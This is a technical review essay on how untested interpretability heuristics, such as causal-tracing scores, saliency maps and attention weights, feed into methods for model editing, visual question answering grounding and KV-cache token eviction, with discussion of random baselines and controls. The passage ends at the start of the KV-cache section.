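# How Untested Interpretability Assumptions Shape the Methods Built on Them

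## How a finding about a model becomes part of a method

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of weights, and none is labeled with what it does. Researchers therefore run the network on chosen inputs, measure what happens inside, and propose explanations, such as that one component tracks grammar and another retrieves the capitals of countries.

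Engineers sometimes build on these readings before anyone has tested whether they support that use. For example, if researchers report that a certain layer stores a fact, an engineer who wants to correct the fact can start with that layer. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey that lists more than 200 papers, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process as locating the component responsible for a behavior and then manipulating it. They acknowledge that the field has no standard way to check a localization, and that interventions "often rely on a single localization method without formal guarantees".

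### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the transformer as the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. However, OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4 or GPT-5, and the evidence for Claude is indirect, coming from Anthropic's research papers.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with two parts.

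The first part is a set of attention heads that work in parallel and move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a total attention weight of one among that token and the ones before it. The head also extracts a value vector from each of those tokens. Its result for token $i$ is the weighted sum $r_i = \sum_j A_{i,j} v_j$, where $A_{i,j}$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is the value vector. Token $j$'s contribution therefore depends on the size of $v_j$ as well as on the weight.

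The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), consists of neurons and handles each token separately. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the token's current vector, and contributes its fixed output vector scaled by that activation. An MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the token's vector has entries.

Neither part replaces the token's vector. Both add to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes one layer's update, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

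$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention heads add and $f_i^l$ is what the MLP adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At the top of the stack, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

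Components in different layers communicate only through the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. Elhage and colleagues also point out that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

### From a reading to a design decision

An interpretive heuristic is a rule for reading a model's internals or gradients as evidence about how the model works, such as "a high attention weight marks an important word." (Gradients measure how much a small change in one number would change the output.) A finding or heuristic becomes a design input when someone uses it to make a choice in a new method, such as which layer to edit or which token to delete.

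*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) rates the actions that interpretability work recommends on two scales: concreteness, meaning how exactly the work specifies the action, and validation, meaning how much evidence there is that the action helps. A recommendation can score high on one and low on the other. For example, "Edit the MLP in layer 6" is very concrete, but the researchers who recommend it may not have tested the same edit in layer 7.

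Most heuristics also involve a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. For example, an engineer may want to know which layer is best to edit. Finding out directly means making and evaluating an edit at every layer, for every fact. Computing a score from a few runs of the unedited model takes much less work, so engineers are tempted to use that score to choose the layer.

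### Four links between a heuristic and a method

In a hypothetical example, a research group studies a language model with 24 layers. The group computes a score for every layer on prompts such as "The capital of France is", and layer 6 scores highest. (Causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores one internal state at a time, is a real procedure that produces such scores.) The group concludes that layer 6 stores these facts. A second group builds an editing method on this conclusion. The method changes the MLP weights in layer 6 until the model gives a new answer, such as "Lyon", and it succeeds for 95 out of 100 facts.

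The score justifies the method only if four conditions hold. We made this list to compare cases, and it is not a standard in the field.

1. The measurement reflects the trained model.
2. The model uses what the researchers measured.
3. The measurement tells where or how to intervene.
4. The method's gain comes from following the measurement.

The score might peak at layer 6 because of the model's architecture or the arithmetic of the score, not because of training. One way to check is to compute the score again on a copy of the model with random weights. If the score still peaks at layer 6, the peak is no evidence about where training put the capital of France. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that researchers too often assume a method faithfully represents meaningful properties of the model without verifying that it does.

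Even a score that depends on training may reflect information that the model never uses. For example, the residual stream at layer 6 can contain information about France that no later component uses to produce the answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the vocabulary of causal inference to make this distinction. Being able to read a concept from a model's activations shows an association. Evidence of that association does not justify the claim that the output depends on the concept, which is a claim about what would happen under an intervention.

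The usual intervention is ablation, which means removing or blanking part of a model to see how its output changes. If blanking the MLP in layer 6 leaves the model unable to name the capital of France, that MLP matters for this prompt, but it may also matter for everything else the model does. Orgad and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that unrelated behavior stays intact, and that the chosen component explains the behavior being studied better than the alternatives do.

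Even if the model does rely on layer 6 to recall capitals, layer 6 could still be a poor place to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that where a model carries information is a separate question from where best to intervene. By their account, a successful edit at the recommended place doesn't show whether edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the localization, whether editing that component is necessary, or whether it is the best option. To find out, the second group would have to edit the other layers too and see whether edits work better in layers with high scores than in layers with low ones.

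The score may also identify a slightly better layer but explain almost none of the method's success, for example if the second group also introduced a better rule for updating the weights. If the new method beats its predecessors by 30 percentage points, and choosing layer 6 over layer 12 accounts for one of those points, most of the improvement comes from the update rule.

### Would layer 12 have worked as well?

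The second group never tried editing at layer 12, so its 95 successes at layer 6 don't show whether the heuristic helped. Edits at layer 12 might mostly fail, in which case the heuristic led to the better choice. They might also succeed 95 times, in which case the choice between these two layers made no difference, or 99 times, in which case following the heuristic resulted in four fewer successful edits.

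The residual stream makes it quite plausible that editing layer 12 would work as well as editing layer 6. If layer 6 adds a vector that favors "Paris", an edited layer 12 can add a larger one that favors "Lyon", and all the layers above receive the sum. But attention heads in layers 7 to 11 may already have copied "Paris" from the token "France" to the position where the model produces its answer, and an edit that acts on the token "France" in layer 12 would then come too late. Researchers have to run the edit to find out whether it works, because knowing the architecture is not enough.

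A random baseline does this systematically by replacing the heuristic's choice with a random one and keeping everything else equal. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares chosen sets of internal features with random sets of the same size and spread over layers, so that only the meaning of the features differs. In the editing example, a random layer would need the same update rule and amount of tuning. If the second group spent weeks adjusting its settings at layer 6 and then ran layer 12 with those settings unchanged, the comparison would favor layer 6.

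A baseline also needs more than one random draw. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The analysis had singled out six of the model's 16 attention heads. With the other ten masked, the model reached an AUC of 0.953 (a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The baseline of 200 random sets of six heads had a mean AUC of 0.869, with a standard deviation of 0.125. Several sets scored above 0.93, others scored below 0.65, and eight did at least as well as the chosen six.

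The chosen heads are therefore at the 96th percentile of the random distribution, which is a pass, though not by a wide margin. Comparing them with a single random set could have made the choice look very effective or no better than chance, depending on which set was drawn.

Methods in other fields have also done surprisingly badly when compared with random selection. *Worse than Random* (2026) examines unsupervised feature selection, where a method picks a few columns of a dataset without seeing the labels. The methods scored more than two standard deviations below the mean for randomly chosen columns in 34% of cases, and more than two above it in only 21%. On some of the datasets, almost any selection of columns was good enough for the classifier, so a method could score very well regardless of its theory of what makes a good column.

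### Why a false heuristic can sit inside a method that works

A benchmark can support the claim that a method works, but showing that it works for the stated reason requires a comparison with versions of the method in which that reason is absent. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, found that papers across machine learning often provide only the benchmark evidence. They cite work by Melis and colleagues on a series of published improvements that their inventors had credited to new network architectures, but that came from better tuning of the training settings.

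Their other example is batch normalization, a widely used technique that rescales the activations inside a network during training. Its inventors said it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift of those activations as the weights change. Lipton and Steinhardt note that the inventors never defined the term precisely, that later work suggested the explanation may be wrong, and that other papers meanwhile repeated it as a well-known fact. The technique remained useful despite the doubts about its explanation.

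A method can reach the same success rate of 95 out of 100 even if the heuristic behind it is false, and this can happen in several ways. Many choices may work equally well, as with the columns above. Another part of the method may produce the improvement. The heuristic may pick a good option by luck, perhaps because layer 6 is easy to edit whatever it stores. Developers also test options before they publish. If the second group tested a handful of layers and kept layer 6 because edits succeeded there, they found the layer by trial and error, and the heuristic served only as an explanation for the choice.

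Joshi and colleagues discuss the "pragmatic" interpretability of Neel Nanda and others, which judges progress by results on well-chosen proxy tasks. They reply that success on a proxy tells us about the real goal only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. For one model and a fixed list of facts, a measured success rate may be all an engineer needs, whether or not the explanation for the method is right. But when a third group computes the score on a model with 48 layers and edits wherever the score peaks, the group is relying on that explanation, because the old success rate was measured on a different model.

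### Never tested, tested for something else, tested on average

Heuristics that enter a method without adequate support vary in how much they have been tested, and some have not been tested at all. For example, one group might mention in its closing discussion that layer 6 "could be a target for editing", and another might adopt the suggestion. Neither group would have done anything improper, but a hypothesis would have become a premise when the second group's paper cited it.

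More often, probably, the evidence for a heuristic comes from a real test of a different claim. Suppose the first group did ablate layer 6, and the model forgot the capital of France. That would be good evidence that the model relies on layer 6, but it wouldn't show whether edits work better there than at layer 12. The difference is easy to miss because "layer 6 stores the fact" can describe both claims. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the reported evidence supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

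A change of data can have the same effect as a change of purpose. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training text contains only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article in Spanish could be responding to either "doctor" or "man", and no test on similar text can show which. An engineer who wants to remove gender bias needs to know, because a neuron that responds to "doctor" is a source of bias, while one that responds to "man" is doing ordinary grammar, and switching it off would damage correct translations.

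A gap is hardest to notice when researchers have tested a heuristic for the right purpose, but only on average. Suppose the second group did edit every layer for all 100 facts, and found that the average success rate peaks at layer 6, as the average score does. The score could still be highest at the wrong layer for every individual fact. Scores might peak at layer 3 for half of the facts and at layer 9 for the other half, in curves so broad that their average peaks at layer 6, while edits work best at layer 6 for every fact. To detect this, the group would have to check, for each fact, whether the layer with the highest score is also the layer where editing works best.

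## Saliency maps used to train models to look at the right part of an image

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it supposedly influenced a model's output. Suppose an image classifier turns the pixel values $x$ into a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, such as "junco", a small bird. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one of those scores:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

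The map has one entry per pixel value, and an entry is large if a tiny change to that value would change the score a lot. For a linear model with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the map is $(w_1, w_2)$. A deep network's map is harder to interpret because the gradient describes only how the score behaves very close to one image. If the score has leveled off there, even an important pixel gets an entry near zero.

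Raw gradients also look noisy, so researchers have devised many variants that give cleaner maps. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. GradCAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, where each position covers a patch of the image, and produces a coarse map of regions. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. Researchers often judged such maps by eye, and a map for "junco" that traced the bird seemed to be a good explanation.

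### Scrambling the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps reflect the trained model, the first of the four links. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers, one block at a time from the output layer down, until no learned weights remained. They recomputed the maps after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of a training set and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. A map that explains how a model connects images with labels should change in both tests.

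Randomizing the weights barely changed the maps from guided backpropagation or from Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative entries no longer matched the original. Such maps multiply the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

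*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images used. Guided backpropagation also passed when tested on purpose-built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A failed check is therefore evidence against a map on the kind of data tested, but not necessarily on other data. Passing isn't strong evidence for a map either, since a map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight regions that the model does not need.

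### From reading maps to training on them

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question about it, such as "What sport is this?" Models often do well on this task without using the image much. In one widely used training set, the answer to about 40% of the questions that begin with "what sport" is "tennis", so a model can score well on such questions by always answering "tennis". VQA-CPv2 penalizes this habit by rearranging the data so that the common answers differ between the training and test sets. UpDn, the model that most of the following experiments use, answers about 63% of questions correctly on the ordinary dataset and about 40% on VQA-CPv2.

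Saliency maps seemed to show what was going wrong in VQA models, which were often sensitive to regions that people would consider irrelevant. The maps also suggested a remedy. If the gradient shows which regions a model relies on, training the model until its gradient matches the regions people mark should make it rely on those regions. An earlier image classification method, called "right for the right reasons", used a similar idea. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes that method as adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the gradient is large at pixels that an annotator has marked as irrelevant.

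*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to UpDn, a model that uses an object detector to divide the image into regions and represents each region as a vector. The human attention maps came from people who had sharpened parts of a blurred image until they could answer a question about it. These maps cover about 6% of the VQA dataset. HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) then proceeds as follows.

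1. Give each region $k$ a human score $s_k = E_{\text{in}} / (E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}})$, where $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the average values of the human map inside and outside the region's box.
2. Give each region $r$ a network score $\alpha_r = \sum_i \partial o_{gt} / \partial P_i^r$, where $o_{gt}$ is the model's score for the correct answer and $P^r$ is the region's vector.
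3. Find the set $M$ of all pairs of regions that the two scores put in opposite orders.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce

$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r',r) \in M} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

The first term shrinks as the model's ranking of the regions approaches the human ranking, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for wrong answers. The first term uses only the order of the regions because human scores lie between 0 and 1, while gradients can have any size. HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CPv2 from 39.5% to 46.7%.

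*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) dropped the requirement to match the whole human ranking. Its method, SCR, starts from a set $I$ of six objects that probably includes the one that matters. The set can come from the human attention maps, from explanations that people wrote for their answers, or from the nouns in the question and answer. To measure the sensitivity $S(a, v)$ of an answer $a$ to an object $v$, SCR takes the gradient of $a$'s probability with respect to $v$'s vector and sums its entries. Training then adds two losses, one after the other.

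The first loss is zero if some object in $I$ has at least as much influence on the correct answer $a_{gt}$ as every object outside it:

$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{v_i \in I} \sum_{v_j \notin I} \max\big(S(a_{gt}, v_j) - S(a_{gt}, v_i),\, 0\big)$$

Call the object that attains this minimum $v^*$. The second loss considers up to five wrong answers (the set $B$) that the model rates above the correct one, and penalizes the model if they are more sensitive to $v^*$ than the correct answer is:

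$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a \in B} w(a)\big(S(a, v^*) - S(a_{gt}, v^*)\big)$$

The weight $w(a)$ is small for near-synonyms of the correct answer, such as "cattle" for "cow". In Wu and Mooney's example, a model given an image of a bathroom answers "bedroom", the most common room in the training data. The sink should count toward "bathroom", and $L_{\text{crit}}$ reduces its influence on "bedroom". SCR reached 49.5% with the written explanations.

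Both methods used gradients similar to those that had passed the randomization checks. Selvaraju and colleagues also tested the second link, whether the model uses what the gradient measures. They masked regions one at a time and recorded how much the model's score for its answer changed. The gradient-based ranking of regions correlated at 0.48 with the ranking from masking, compared with 0.10 for the model's attention weights. After training with HINT, gradients also agreed better with human attention maps on new images.

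Evidence supported the heuristic behind HINT, and accuracy had gone up, but neither team reported results from using the same losses to push the model toward the wrong regions. Wu and Mooney's object sets built from nouns alone contained only 57% of the objects in the sets from written explanations and 54% of those in the sets from attention maps. Accuracy with the nouns was still 48.5%, one point below the best result. Wu and Mooney presented this as good news because it meant SCR could do without human annotation, but it could also have meant that the choice of regions hardly mattered.

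### The same gain from random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran the missing comparison by training HINT and SCR with the human scores, with inverted scores ($1 - s$, so that the least relevant regions ranked highest), and with random numbers between 0 and 1. The random numbers stayed fixed in one version, and in the other they changed on every pass through the data, so the model had no consistent region to learn. The table gives average percent accuracy on VQA-CPv2 over five runs.

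| Regions used in training | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

UpDn without either method scored 40.1% on the test set and 84.0% on the training set. Every version in the table gained about 8 or 9 points on the test set, whichever regions it used. The differences between versions of the same method were not statistically significant (all p ≥ 0.3). A lack of significance doesn't prove that the versions are equal, but the largest gap is 0.2 points, far smaller than the gain that the human regions were supposed to explain.

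Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, meaning that the extra loss keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the training set fell by 8 to 14 points. The model became less biased toward the answers that were common in training, which helps on VQA-CPv2 because those answers are less common in the test set. The results for yes/no questions fit this explanation. "No" is the more frequent answer in training and "yes" in testing, and accuracy on these questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and 70.3% with SCR. On the ordinary dataset, where the common answers stay the same, losing this bias should lower accuracy. Accuracy did fall, from 64.4% to 61.3% with both methods, when the researchers fine-tuned only on the questions that had human cues, as they had on VQA-CPv2.

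If forgetting is enough, a method with no regions at all should work too. Shrestha and colleagues built one by adding a term that pushes the model's score for every answer toward zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P(A), A_{gt}) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}(P(A), \mathbf{0})$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted scores are from target scores. $P(A)$ holds the model's scores for all possible answers, and $A_{gt}$ holds the correct ones. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% on the VQA-CPv2 test set, more than HINT and almost as much as SCR.

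They also checked how often a correct answer was properly grounded, meaning that the region with the highest sensitivity was among the three that people considered most relevant. This was true of only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's, though both figures were higher than for the versions trained on irrelevant or random regions. The human cues improved grounding somewhat, but this contributed almost nothing to overall accuracy. In terms of the four links, the method worked and the heuristic had some support, but the gain did not come from following the heuristic.

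The overall scores hide one advantage of the human cues. On questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human explanations and 45.1% with random regions. The random version made up the difference on yes/no questions, where it scored 74.7%. A model can improve on yes/no questions just by answering "yes" more often, so results from a test without them might have been more favorable to human supervision.

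### VisFIS changes the objectives

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accepted the criticism and asked whether human annotations could help if the training objectives used them differently. Their method, VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision), keeps the usual loss for wrong answers and adds four other losses.

- **Sufficiency.** Blank out every region that people consider unimportant, and train the model to give the right answer from what is left.
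- **Uncertainty.** Blank out the important regions instead, and train the model to spread its probability evenly over all answers.
- **Invariance.** Push the gradient scores of unimportant regions toward zero.
- **Alignment.** Make the model's gradient scores similar to the human scores, using cosine similarity where HINT used a ranking loss.

Only the invariance and alignment objectives use a saliency map. The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives change the input and train the model on how its answer should respond, so they don't depend on whether the gradient accurately reflects what the model relies on. HINT had relied on the gradient for all of its extra training signal.

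Ying and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, each with a test set whose common answers differ from those in training. CLEVR-XAI uses computer-generated scenes with exact annotations, and the other two use photographs. They left yes/no and number questions out of VQA-HAT. The table shows UpDn's accuracy on the shifted test sets, in percent.

| Method | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
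| No region supervision | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| HINT's objective | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR's objective | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random regions | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

With random regions, VisFIS did worse than training without region supervision. That makes sense, because a model trained to give the same answer after regions are blanked at random must often identify an object that is no longer there. VisFIS also improved accuracy by about 1 to 3 points on test sets with unchanged answer frequencies, where a method that works by forgetting should lose accuracy. On CLEVR-XAI, the gain shrinks to 4.7 points against a stricter baseline, training with randomly blanked regions and no human input, which reaches 39.1%. The gain was only about one point with LXMERT, a transformer that was much more accurate to begin with.

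It is less clear that VisFIS succeeds by making the model's saliency maps more like human explanations. Ying and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it resembles the human one and faithful if it reflects what the model used. Among predictions with the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation was also highly plausible and about 12.5% of the time when it was least plausible. For unfaithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relation to accuracy. Ying and colleagues conclude that supervision helps by making faithful explanations more plausible, but they acknowledge that the trends need not be causal.

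In their ablations on CLEVR-XAI, however, the full method had the best accuracy, but its maps agreed less with the human ones than the baseline's did. Average agreement (rank correlation multiplied by 100) was 22.7 for the full method and 28.8 for the baseline. The alignment objective alone raised agreement to 37.2 and accuracy to 41.6%, two points below the full method's accuracy. Human annotations improved these models, but a closer match between the maps explains at most part of the improvement.

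### Did the model have the right regions to look at?

Flawed training data might also help explain why HINT and SCR failed. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the object detector often misses or misidentifies the object a question is about. In their GQA experiments, only 30% of the training questions came with all the necessary information. A box can also overlap the right location but represent the wrong object, and more than half of the objects that the usual matching procedure labeled relevant were irrelevant. Much of the "human" supervision therefore directed the models to the wrong objects.

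Reich and Schultz repaired the training inputs by inserting the missing objects, and tested on shifted questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. A model without region supervision scored 62.5%, HINT 64.2%, SCR 64.3% and VisFIS 68.8%. With the original inputs, HINT had scored slightly below its baseline on the same questions. These results don't fully answer Shrestha and colleagues, because the comparison didn't include models trained on random regions. VisFIS dropped to 66.4% with the earlier, looser matching procedure, which is some indirect evidence that the regions matter. But the same change lowered HINT's score by less than a point, and on VQA-HAT the repairs brought no consistent benefit.

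VQA-CPv2 was also a poor test of grounding. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) measured whether UpDn's answers on this benchmark depended on the relevant objects. UpDn answered 36% of the questions correctly with poor grounding and only 14% correctly with good grounding. A model's score on VQA-CPv2 can therefore rise without better grounding, or fail to rise with it. Reich and Schultz built a stricter test by altering the representation of the relevant object, for example from a cat to a dog, while leaving the question unchanged. UpDn's accuracy on this test was 16.3%, and it rose to 64.4% after training on repaired inputs, without any of the region losses.

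### Controls in the work of 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to train models to match human or automatic region labels, now often by supervising attention instead of gradients. Their controls vary widely. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) trains vision-language models on recordings of where people looked. This raised the share of the model's ten most attended image patches that fell within the human gaze area from 42% to 68%. The paper calls this alignment a key factor in its performance gains. HINT's maps had also moved closer to human ones, yet training with random regions produced the same accuracy. The increased overlap shows that the training changed the model's attention, but not that this change improved its answers.

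*Divisive Decisions* (2025) uses human annotations to guide the difference between a classifier's saliency maps for its two classes. AUROC, a standard measure of accuracy, rose from 0.602 to 0.651 for detecting synthetic faces, but the method didn't help detect fake irises. These results could arise because the annotations are useful or because the added training constraint happens to regularize the model well. Running the method with scrambled annotations is the direct way to distinguish these explanations.

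*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) alters parts of an image to find the regions a model's answer depends on, and uses those regions as training labels because they may differ from those a person would choose. The experiments compare training on these labels with ordinary training and with training on boxes from three other automatic sources. None of the four baselines uses random regions, so the comparison can rank the sources of labels but can't show how much training on any reasonable-looking box would have helped.

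Two other papers come closer to the control that Shrestha and colleagues recommended. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a classifier together with a second network that learns which regions to highlight, then compares the learned regions with fixed alternatives, including one based only on pixel brightness, which has little to do with the task. The learned regions did better than all the fixed ones. *GazeAct* (2026) supervises a robot's visual attention with the gaze of its human operators. It also tests replacing the gaze data with generic targets, targets at the center of the image and targets from a saliency method. These substitutes improved some tasks, so part of the benefit seems to come from shaping attention in almost any way, but real gaze gave the highest success rate on every task.

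Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, train vision-language models to attend to the regions they mention in their written reasoning. They noticed that these models tend to attend to the borders of an image, which raised the possibility that their method helped only by drawing attention back to the center. Their ablations ruled this out. They also found that training had mostly changed the models' text to fit their existing attention patterns, producing shorter steps that referred to larger regions. When they controlled for this change in the text, they found that attention to the mentioned regions had also increased.

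## Attention weights used to decide which tokens to discard

A model with attention computes attention weights as part of its normal operation, whereas a saliency map takes extra computation. For each token the weights add up to one, so it's natural to read them as a breakdown of what the model relied on. Many researchers in the 2010s read them this way, often highlighting the most heavily weighted words in a text. Engineers later used the weights to choose which tokens a language model could delete from its memory.

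### The debate over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the first of these uses on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Most of their models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. One attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model predicts from the sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction.

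They also ranked the words by gradient and by a leave-one-out score, which measures how far the prediction moves when a word is removed from the input. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB movie reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. Across all datasets, attention's average τ with leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other than with attention.

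Agreement improved when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately. On IMDB, τ between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network was the problem, because the hidden state at one word also carries information about the words around it. A large weight on that position is therefore not necessarily a large weight on that word. Transformers also mix information between tokens in every layer.

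For the second test, they held the hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times per text. The prediction often barely moved, even for texts where one word had received most of the attention. They then searched for the most different weights $\tilde\alpha$ that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For a single alternative, the search amounts to

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

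JSD (Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures how much two sets of weights differ, up to a maximum of about 0.69. TVD (total variation distance) measures how far the predicted probabilities move, and its limit, $\epsilon$, was 0.01 for classification. In one negative review, the model had attended mainly to "waste". The search moved the attention to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. For many texts the search got close to the maximum JSD. Diabetes detection in hospital records was an exception, because a few words are decisive there and moving attention away from them changed positive predictions.

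Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, found the same pattern in other medical predictions. Adding attention to a recurrent network raised its AUC by about 10 points, yet the weights correlated only weakly with gradients. So attention can be very useful to a model even if its weights are a poor explanation of the model's predictions.

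Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the conclusions from altered weights. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace broke that connection when they chose new weights separately for each text. The average IMDB review has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, and it isn't surprising that alternative weights exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

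"Attention is not not Explanation" began with a baseline that gave every word the same weight. On news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model hardly needed its attention layer, and changing the weights there could reveal little about attention. On the diabetes data, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Retraining the models with different random seeds alone changed the weights a lot for patients without diabetes, which made the altered weights look less remarkable.

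Another experiment gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On IMDB, this model scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the BiLSTM's. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contained information about the words that was useful to a different model.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original model $b$ while attending to different words:

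$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

KL also measures the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. On IMDB, one model trained this way scored 0.906, about the same as the original, with an average JSD of 0.405. Alternative weights therefore exist even under the stricter rules, though they were less extreme than those found separately for each text. The simple model usually did worse with these weights, scoring 0.700 on IMDB with those from a more divergent version. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention captures something meaningful, but that their results should worry anyone who wants the one true explanation of a prediction.

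Neither paper studied deleting tokens to save memory. Their most relevant evidence was the modest correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out scores, which both sides accepted. This correlation doesn't settle whether attention weights can identify the tokens to delete, because it was measured in recurrent networks and across the whole ranking of words. A method that deletes tokens only needs to separate the ones to keep from the rest, and Jain and Wallace acknowledged that agreement might be strong among the top few words.

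*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a more recent study of a language model, gives another reason for caution. It examines why models sometimes use a word they have been told not to use. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, attention to its mention in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it did not. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both, so these weights did not indicate whether the model would follow the instruction.

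### Keeping the tokens with the most attention

When a transformer generates text, each attention head compares a query vector $q_i$ from the newest token with a key vector $k_j$ from every token so far:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. The key and value vectors of past tokens stay the same, so the model stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token. *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with 30 billion parameters that processes 128 texts of 1,024 tokens at once and needs a 180 GB cache.

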